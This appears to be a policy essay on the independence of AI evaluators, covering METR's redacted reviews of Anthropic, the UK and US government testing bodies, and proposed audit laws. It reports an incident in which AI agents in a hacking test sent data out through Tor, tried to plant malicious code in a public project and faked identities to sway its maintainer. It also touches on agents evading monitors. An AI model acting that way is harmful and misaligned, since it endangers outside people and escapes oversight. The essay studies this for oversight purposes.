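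Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Accenture were also working as evaluators. Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large, so Anthropic's fee is presumably a small part of its income, but the team doing the work may still depend on the contract.

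### What Anthropic redacted

The first big test of the new terms came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase.

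Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up other AI developers. METR listed which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not.

Amodei's promise covered key findings, and on that reading Anthropic kept it. But the redactions leave readers little means of checking METR's conclusion. In the terms of Frechette's survey of communication models, they moved the finding away from verifiable evidence and towards cheap talk, so its value depends mostly on how much readers trust METR.

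The terms of METR's reviews changed a good deal over 13 months, and not always in the same direction.

| METR's work | What it saw | The company's power over the text | How the company used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, written answers, one staff interview to check them | Review before publication | No changes |
| February risk report, May 2026 | Extra documents and correspondence | Redaction and veto | Neither |
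| Frontier Risk Report on four companies | Internal models and non-public answers | Redaction and silent exit, but no approval | Removed some details |
| August risk report on misalignment, 20 October 2026 | The internal report only | Redaction and veto | Neither |
| Research speed-up, 5 November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redaction | Removed most of the key evidence |

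The veto in the fourth row came a month after Amodei's promise. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they agreed to the work before Anthropic announced the new arrangements, and that they expected different terms in future. They made minor changes to wording and method after hearing from Anthropic, but did not change their conclusions.

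The companies made the most redactions where METR had seen the most. An evaluator that reads only a company's polished report learns few secrets it could disclose, so a lack of redactions may reflect shallow access rather than editorial freedom.

Deep access still had a benefit that the public could see, because METR could compare Anthropic's private and public statements. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's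 public statement was accurate but left out the uncertainty in the private version, as happened with the Iraq estimate in 2002.

In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. It published that judgement 16 weeks after the mid-July date. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

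On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs a UK House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the report. White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted version (White, 2026). White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

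### Trade secrets and staff who might leave

The companies have a reasonable case for some control. An embedded evaluator may learn which training methods work, and that knowledge could be worth billions to a competitor. Evaluators often work with several developers, and Charnock and colleagues note that they could unintentionally pass on what they have learned. According to Reuters, the companies told evaluators they also feared that embedded staff might take secrets to rivals. Even a careful evaluator can be hacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

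Safety can also be a reason for secrecy. If METR published exactly how Anthropic had doubled its rate of progress, other developers could copy the methods, and the report would worsen the risk it describes. In 2025, METR judged on similar grounds that the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report were justified and that publishing the missing details would have had little or no benefit for safety.

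The same fact can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of danger. For example, a new method that makes research twice as fast is valuable to competitors, and it is also what an evaluator of research speed most needs to describe. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. The company has the final say over what counts as confidential, so it can remove embarrassing evidence by calling it confidential, and outsiders cannot tell when it has done so. METR's right to describe what is missing helps only as far as METR can use it without revealing the secret.

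Two of the protections under discussion could do harm. One would have company employees watch the embedded teams at work. An engineer with doubts about a model is less likely to voice them in front of a colleague who may report back. The other would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. With so few qualified evaluators, this could leave each dependent on a single company, and it would make a comparison like the Frontier Risk Report much harder.

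Companies have less damaging ways to protect confidential information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and logs of which files an evaluator opened, all of which other industries use. They consider leaks unlikely and think companies can probably manage the risk. Requiring embedded evaluators to wait before joining a competitor would address the worry about departing staff more directly than a ban on working for two developers.

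Anthropic could also show the redacted evidence to a second evaluator under the same confidentiality rules and let it say publicly whether it agreed with METR. The public would learn nothing more about Anthropic's methods, but it would no longer have to rely on one organisation's assessment of them.

### Evaluators from the same circle

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the field's independence as well as its science. One criticism is that evaluators belong to the same small social world as the people they assess, and a second opinion is worth less when it comes from someone who thinks like the first. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had earlier led alignment research at OpenAI and later served as one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. METR's founder,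 Beth Barnes, also came from OpenAI. Researchers move between developers and evaluators, and many of them share an early interest in the risks of advanced AI.

These ties do not prove capture. Carpenter and Moss would ask for evidence that a company had shifted METR's findings, and METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public. The ties exist partly because, until recently, few people outside this circle knew how to test such models. An evaluator with no connection to it might accept a survey that METR's staff would recognise as weak.

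It is also unclear which way a shared outlook would bias the findings. People in this circle tend to worry more than most about AI escaping human control, so they may overstate that danger. But they may also share the developers' belief that careful companies should keep building powerful models, and so ask how to release a model safely rather than whether to release it. Pei's model suggests that the bias would show up in which subjects they choose to study. METR concentrates on autonomy, loss of control and the automation of research. Someone more worried about fraud, surveillance or lost jobs would have picked different tests, and METR's conclusions could all be correct without addressing those concerns.

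Accenture comes from outside the circle, but Anthropic pays it. METR is part of the circle and refuses Anthropic's money. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose site offers free models that compete with Anthropic's. That competition gives Hugging Face more reason than the others to look for faults, making it closer to an opposing advocate in Dewatripont and Tirole's terms. But a company worried about its trade secrets would be least willing to open its files to such an evaluator.

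## Government AI testing bodies in Britain and the United States

Anthropic has said that government or pooled money would be a better way to pay evaluators than its own fees. Britain and the United States each already run a publicly funded evaluator, and neither evaluator needs developers' business to stay open. But both depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and on the government of the day for their existence.

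### Two offices without a statute

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff answer to a minister. The American centre is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. The department created the centre in November 2023 at President Joe Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Neither body was created by legislation, so either government could probably merge, rename or redirect its own without a legislative vote.

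| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Directorate of the science department | Unit of NIST, created at a president's direction |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary, with partners including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft | Voluntary, with partners including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI |
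| Public results on named models | Regular | Reportedly halted in June 2026 |
| Power to demand a model or stop a release | None | None |

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, puts the American center's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. Donors promised METR, a charity, about seven times the American center's budget in six months of 2026.

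The British institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and it recruits well despite paying less than private companies. The Associated Press calls the American centre "tiny" and reports that staff have left. The centre's newest agreements with developers, from May 2026, cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

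### What the British tests have changed

The AI Security Institute mainly claims to improve safeguards, not to influence whether a model is released. In 2024 it wrote that developers could strengthen a model's defences once testers had told them which attacks worked. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites an annual report in which the institute's parent department credits it with identifying "dozens of vulnerabilities" before release. The department is reporting on its own institute, and a developer may not fix a flaw after hearing about it.

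The companies' own accounts fill part of that gap. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had fixed two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product within one business day of the American centre reporting them. Anthropic said at about the same time that it had restructured its safeguards because of an attack government testers found. A specific fix is better evidence than a count of vulnerabilities, though companies like to look cooperative.

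The UK's AI Security Institute has become more willing to name the models it criticises. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes an earlier period when the institute had published only two detailed evaluations, along with anonymous results for 22 models. Testers had made 1.8 million attempts to get those models to misbehave and recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Every model was vulnerable, but customers could not tell which was worst because the results were anonymous. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists several 2026 reports on named models. One, from 28 September, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

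That is some evidence against capture by industry, since OpenAI is one of the companies whose goodwill the institute needs. The evidence isn't conclusive, because outsiders can't see what the institute chose not to publish.

Ministers have also changed the institute's remit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* originally put both safety and security in scope. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime. The change seems to have been smaller than the new name suggests. The institute's October 2024 list of priorities did not mention bias either, and since the renaming it has published work on chatbots that inform or misinform voters, models that flatter their users, and productivity at work. Still, a minister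 narrowed the remit by announcement, which bears on the institute's independence because independence includes the freedom to choose what to study.

### Seventeen days without new models

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have access.

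An unnamed senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Securing government systems first is sensible if the delay is short, since a model that is good at hacking could expose weaknesses in government networks. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

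Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn the request, though neither the companies nor the president's representatives immediately responded when Reuters asked about it (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

The institute lost access to the models because a foreign government asked its suppliers to wait, and because it had no legal right to that access. British ministers could protect its budget, but they could not protect its access. Nobody is known to have objected to its findings.

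### The incident in the institute's own tests

The institute's most serious known failure did not result from outside pressure. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff had been testing AI agents on a hacking challenge, with 122 runs across seven models. They had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see the most the models could do.

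The institute counted 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations, across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade its maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. It found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided.

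It also admitted specific mistakes:

- It had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models, and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.
- Nobody was monitoring the tests as they ran. General security monitoring caught the problem afterwards.
- Errors in some task instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task.

The institute published this account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after adding internet controls and live monitoring (AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). The institute deserves credit for its candour, but it could hardly have kept the matter secret, because it had to tell GitHub, which hosted the project, and the users the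 agent had approached.

The institute also said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and that the two were still working out the scope. The institute is therefore choosing its own reviewer and negotiating what the reviewer will examine, as developers do. METR understands the subject, but it tests models from the same companies as the institute does. The institute defended its set-up as common practice among evaluators, and another evaluator may be reluctant to call that practice careless. Britain's National Audit Office could examine the institute without the institute's consent, though it would need to borrow technical expertise.

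### What is confirmed about the American centre

The American centre's remit changed when it dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping systems secure. An office that must both help an industry and test its products has a reason to test them leniently, even if no company asks it to.

A presidential order of 2 June 2026 gave the National Security Agency the job of deciding which models are advanced enough for a federal review before release. Developers submit models voluntarily, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

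Officials have confirmed little else on the record. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was the centre's director for four days. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out because of his ties to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him in April and resigned in July. Commerce spokespeople told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, would serve as acting director. As of November, the centre still had no permanent director.

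The more serious claims come from people who did not give their names:

- **June.** The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on leading models (Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, summarises the story). Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was reportedly one of the officials who gave the instruction. Testing inside government was to continue.
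- **October.** The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the pair to co-manage the centre six months earlier. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) could not immediately reach either the White House or Commerce for comment.
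- **November.** Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House issued a statement about its wider AI plans but did not answer specific questions about the centre.

The halt is the best supported of these claims. Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios about it on 30 June, and the Associated Press reported as fact that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The halt was not complete, because in July the British institute published a joint assessment with the centre, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models at hacking. That result may well be right, since the British took part in the tests. But if the centre can publish comparisons that favour American companies and not reports that embarrass them,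 the public will be misled even if every published finding is accurate.

### Political control or a hearing

Critics who spoke to the Associated Press worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Their main evidence is that Cairncross reportedly helped to order the publication halt and that his office asked companies to withhold models from the British. In November the same office declined to release key documents on the government's voluntary testing scheme, although it had settled a lawsuit over them with a campaign group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The administration also dismissed the leaders of the National Intelligence Council in 2025 after an unwelcome finding, so its testers have reason to be careful about what they report.

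The centre may instead have been too far from policymakers to influence them. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce showed why the centre's leaders should be closer to the people making AI policy. Others told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Events in June lend this some support. According to SAN, the Commerce Department cited national security when it made Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models at the time. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* describes a leading product going out of use within hours. The US government can evidently stop a model, although its testing centre cannot. It is not publicly known whether the centre's tests had any part in that decision. If they didn't, a tester who reports to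 the White House might have more influence on the next such decision. Robert Gates made much the same argument about intelligence analysts.

Closer access explains the plan to move staff, but not why the centre stopped publishing. Secrecy about a model's hacking ability can be justified, because a detailed report might help attackers. But that risk more easily justifies removing details or delaying a report, as METR does, than halting all publication. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests have already weakened trust in the administration's oversight of AI, and private findings will not restore it.

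The evidence so far suggests that the centre has lost much of its independence, but nobody has shown that this has changed its findings. There are no reports of an official asking the centre to rewrite an assessment, whereas Joe Kent did ask the intelligence council to rewrite one in the dispute over Tren de Aragua. The centre could be giving the White House frank and alarming advice that outsiders never see.

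### Capture by government

Because both bodies are publicly funded, neither loses income if a developer dislikes its report, so they have only a weak incentive to please developers in order to be rehired. Some incentive remains because developers can withhold their next model, and a tester on a government salary may hope for a better-paid job at one of the companies. Public funding also cannot protect an evaluator from pressure by the government that provides it.

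A government that wants a softer finding can order it, usually lawfully, whereas a company has to offer something or threaten to withdraw it. The government can also replace the director, change the remit or classify the report. Elected governments are entitled to set an agency's priorities, so control alone doesn't prove capture. Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence of deliberate action by an industry, so it needs adapting. The equivalent evidence for a government would be that an official knew a result, disliked it for political reasons and had the finding changed.

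The direction of the bias is also harder to predict. A developer nearly always wants reassurance about its own model. A government may want lenient findings about companies it is promoting, and harsh ones about foreign rivals or a domestic company that has fallen out of favour. Anthropic fell out of favour in February 2026, when the Pentagon effectively blacklisted it after it refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Unlike the decision-maker in Crawford and Sobel's model, readers of a government report may not know which way to correct for the bias.

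The two kinds of capture can also combine. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to help build a domestic industry of AI testing firms, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They accept that this would require a wider mandate. Helping to build the industry would also give the institute a stake in the success of firms such as Faculty and Apollo Research, whose work it might need to criticise.

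Protecting a testing body from capture by companies can make capture by ministers more likely. A legal right to test every new model would end the British institute's dependence on the companies' goodwill, and it would have prevented the gap in September if the law bound American developers. But by Laffont and Tirole's reasoning, ministers would then have a stronger motive to interfere, because they would gain more from controlling a more powerful tester. The right would therefore need to come with protection for the director and a duty to publish that ministers could not suspend.

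Having testers in two countries already offers some protection, because the White House cannot dismiss anyone at the British institute. If both bodies tested the same model and reported separately, a large difference between their findings would be a warning that one of them was under pressure. This would require both governments to allow publication and developers to give both bodies the model at the same time.

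## What laws and proposals would change for AI evaluators

An AI developer can usually refuse an outside evaluator whose terms it dislikes, and even the British and American government testers need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model. A law could remove that choice. How much such a law would help depends on seven features: who selects the evaluator, who pays, whether the evaluator has a right of access, whether it can publish freely, whether the developer must respond, whether a second authority receives the findings, and whether the developer can dismiss the evaluator.

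The table compares four texts on these points. The Illinois General Assembly passed SB 315 in May 2026. AI companies can sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with its AI Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the main federal bill. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund that would choose and pay evaluators.

| | Illinois SB 315 | EU code | FRONTIER Act, largest developers | Compulsory fund |
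|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed bodies | Fund's administrator |
| Who pays | Developer, whatever the result | Not specified | Developer | Developers, through compulsory fees |
| Access by right | Yes, to what the audit reasonably needs | "Appropriate" access, undefined | Yes, including staff and systems | Yes, with binding arbitration |
| Freedom to publish | No, developer publishes a redacted report | Not guaranteed | No, but officials can review the redactions | Public statement of the result and its limits |
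| Duty to respond | No | No specific duty | Yes, within 14 days | Yes, in writing |
| Second authority | State officials, who get a redacted copy | EU's AI Office, through the developer's own report | Commerce Department, at the same time as the developer | Oversight body |
| Removal protection | No | No | No | Developer can object only to a conflict of interest or poor qualifications |

### Audits that developers arrange

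Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of the largest developers of advanced AI, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in July. Each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

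The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, though the developer may forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The developer cannot make payment depend on the result, but it can respond to a harsh report by hiring somebody else the next year, so the auditor still has an incentive to be lenient in order to be rehired. The law also bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. An early dispute could well be over whether this covers a business partnership, such as Accenture's with Anthropic.

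An Illinois auditor has to judge whether the developer has complied with the law, which requires the developer to follow its own published safety framework, so a developer with a lax framework could pass. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but the law's list of violations does not separately mention refusing to give the auditor a document.

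The EU code requires companies to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). But it excuses a company that has searched and found nobody qualified.

The table omits the schemes in California and Connecticut because they are voluntary for developers. Under California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, a state agency can designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI systems against stated requirements. Kalkar and colleagues note that the law does not require any developer to use one. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register that AI auditors must join by 2029.

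In May, Connecticut began a pilot under a state law, HB 5222, that lets up to five approved organisations assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Companies that pass can use the result to support their case in civil lawsuits. That may attract companies to the pilot, but it also gives them a financial reason to look for the most lenient assessor.

A bill in the New York State Senate comes closer to dealing with how verifiers are selected. It would let developers choose their own verifier, with some restrictions, but only until 2029.

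### The federal bills

In June 2026, members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have the federal government license IVOs and require the largest developers to hire them (DLA Piper, 2026). The FRONTIER Act is a separate bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five cosponsors from both parties. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) names Trahan among them.

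Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Great American AI Act has gone far. Kalkar and colleagues' list of legislation, which runs to October, still describes the first as introduced and the second as a draft. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The FRONTIER Act would require an annual audit much like Illinois's for large developers. Stricter rules would apply to those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years:

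1. The developer hires an IVO that the Commerce Department has licensed.
2. The IVO can ask for unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems, and its report must describe any important limit on what it saw.
3. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the department and the developer simultaneously.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough, and the developer must send this opinion to the department.
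5. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or use inside the company.

Sending the report to both at once makes it harder for a developer to hide a finding, and the deadlines mean that a recommendation needs an answer. But the developer still chooses the IVO, and the bill doesn't stop it from switching to another after an unfavorable report.

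The bill would also discourage leniency by requiring the department to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. That gives IVOs a good reason to put warnings in writing, though an IVO might protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness and so hide the serious ones. But the bill would also reduce the legal risk of leniency, because victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The department could also order a further assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much as the engineering colleges re-measured pollution in Gujarat.

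The IVO would have to decide whether safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would give a risk assessor part of the decision-maker's job. That decision is also a far looser judgement than whether a known attack works, and the experiments on forensic experts suggest that looser judgements are more open to bias.

Political control is another weakness. An under secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary would grant and revoke licences, and the same department's testing centre reportedly had to stop publishing in June. The bill requires Congress's auditors to report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry, but not on whether they are independent of the government. It would also bar states from imposing new audit obligations on developers, which would probably displace the Illinois audits. States could therefore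 do little if a future Secretary licensed lenient IVOs.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would go further, with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

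### How much an audit can establish

A law that requires an audit does not determine how thorough the audit will be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors rely on | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests through an API and the company's own statements | Gaps between written policy and practice |
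| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings, decision records, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Access to everything, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Evasion techniques nobody has thought of |

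Suppose a company says it has not secretly trained a more dangerous model. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's word for it. An AAL-2 auditor examines a sample of training records, which would not reveal a project the company had kept out of them. An AAL-3 auditor accounts for all the computing power the company has used and looks for any unexplained use. An AAL-4 auditor also tests the hardware, in case somebody has falsified the accounts.

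Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year and the two higher levels no earlier than 2027. Their independence rules also tighten with each level, but they don't require someone other than the audited company to pay until AAL-3. Outside payment, the safeguard with the best experimental support, would therefore arrive only with audits that nobody could yet carry out. A government could introduce it much sooner, because a fund can pay for a three-week test as easily as for a three-year one.

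Illinois does not specify an assurance level. One developer could pay for a few weeks of interviews and another for a year of close inspection, and both could truthfully say that an independent auditor had passed them. Brundage and colleagues also propose that each audit conclusion expire when its assumptions no longer hold, for example after the company changes the model.

### Where an evaluator can take a warning

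An evaluator who works inside a company may discover a danger months before the next formal report. Charnock and colleagues set out four possible arrangements for such a warning:

- The company has no formal procedure.
- The evaluator tells a senior employee responsible for safety.
- The evaluator tells the board or another oversight body.
- The evaluator tells the government.

One proposal is to start with a named senior employee who is formally accountable for the company's response to concerns. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The government would hear about particularly serious problems the company had failed to deal with.

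The same procedure would have different effects at different companies. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but Anthropic's trust mainly appoints directors, so a warning to the trust might not stop a launch planned for the following week. Each stage also takes time. If the employee and then the board take two weeks each, a model due out in three weeks will be on sale before the government hears anything.

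The FRONTIER Act would avoid that delay for formal reports, but staff may speak less freely to an evaluator who reports directly to a regulator. A reasonable compromise would let the evaluator skip a stage whenever the release date falls before the company's deadline to reply.

Charnock and colleagues would also give embedded evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, and require a specific reason each time access is refused. METR and Redwood Research did not have that level of access when they spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

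Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, including the recommendations the company had not yet dealt with. The company could remove sensitive details but not findings it merely disliked, and the evaluator would say whether the cuts affected the conclusions. The company would then state publicly which recommendations it would adopt and how. This arrangement resembles the National Transportation Safety Board's right to a reply, except that the company would grant it by contract and could decline to renew that contract.

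Evaluators can also set minimum terms themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has published minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering independence, access and transparency. Charnock and colleagues report that the Forum has also endorsed embedded assessments and outlined what would make them credible. Kalkar and colleagues favour a rule from Stosz and colleagues (2025) that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family hold shares.

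Such conditions work only if evaluators are willing to turn down contracts that lack them. If three evaluators refuse a contract that lets the developer veto the report and a fourth accepts it, the developer gets its evaluation and the three who refused lose access. A law or a regulator could prevent this by recognising only evaluations that meet the conditions.

### A compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a plan in which developers would pay for evaluations but have no say in who carries them out. The plan has precedents in the United States, where listed companies must fund the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's review of their products since 1992.

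An oversight body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs, and for what kind of work. A separately governed administrator would collect the fees and run the fund. For each evaluation, qualified IVOs would submit plans stating what they would test, how, and what evidence they needed. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would compare the plans on quality first and cost second. If several IVOs were equally suitable, the committee would rotate the work among them or hold a competition.

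The administrator would pay at agreed milestones, such as delivery of the final report. An IVO would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. It also could not sell the company advice on fixing the problems it found, because that business could become worth more than the evaluation.

This would remove much of the rehire incentive, as a lottery and a central fund together helped to do in Gujarat. It would also protect evaluators from dismissal better than any of the laws, because the developer would not hire them. But an IVO that wanted more work would need to please the committee's members. If they came mostly from the AI industry or owed their seats to one minister, IVOs would depend on the industry or that minister instead of on the developer. Kalkar and colleagues would bar companies and IVOs from governing the fund and have outsiders audit its accounts every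 year.

The public would see less under this plan than METR publishes now. The full report would go to the company and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. Everyone else would get a short statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limits.

### When a developer refuses access

Suppose the fund assigns an IVO to find out whether a company's internal AI agents can evade the systems that monitor them. The IVO's plan asks for three months of monitoring logs. The oversight body agrees that the request is proportionate, but the company refuses because the logs would reveal its training methods. The case would then run as follows:

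1. The company has to propose an alternative. It offers a summary that its own staff have written.
2. The IVO records that it cannot check the summary against anything, and explains which conclusions it could not reach without the logs.
3. An arbitration authority decides whether the summary is good enough. It rules that it is not, and orders the company to let the IVO read the logs in a secure room.
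4. The company still refuses. The IVO completes the tests it can do and reports what passed, what failed and what it could not assess. On monitoring, its finding is "insufficient evidence".
5. The fund pays the IVO in full, because it followed its plan. The company cannot replace it with an IVO that would accept the summary.
6. The public statement says that the IVO could not assess the monitoring. Regulators, insurers and customers decide what to do about it.

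Currently, an evaluator in this position can decline to give an opinion, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6, and the company can still release the model. The fund would put the gap on an official record, but the gap would not block a release by itself, because Kalkar and colleagues want findings to serve as evidence for other people's decisions.

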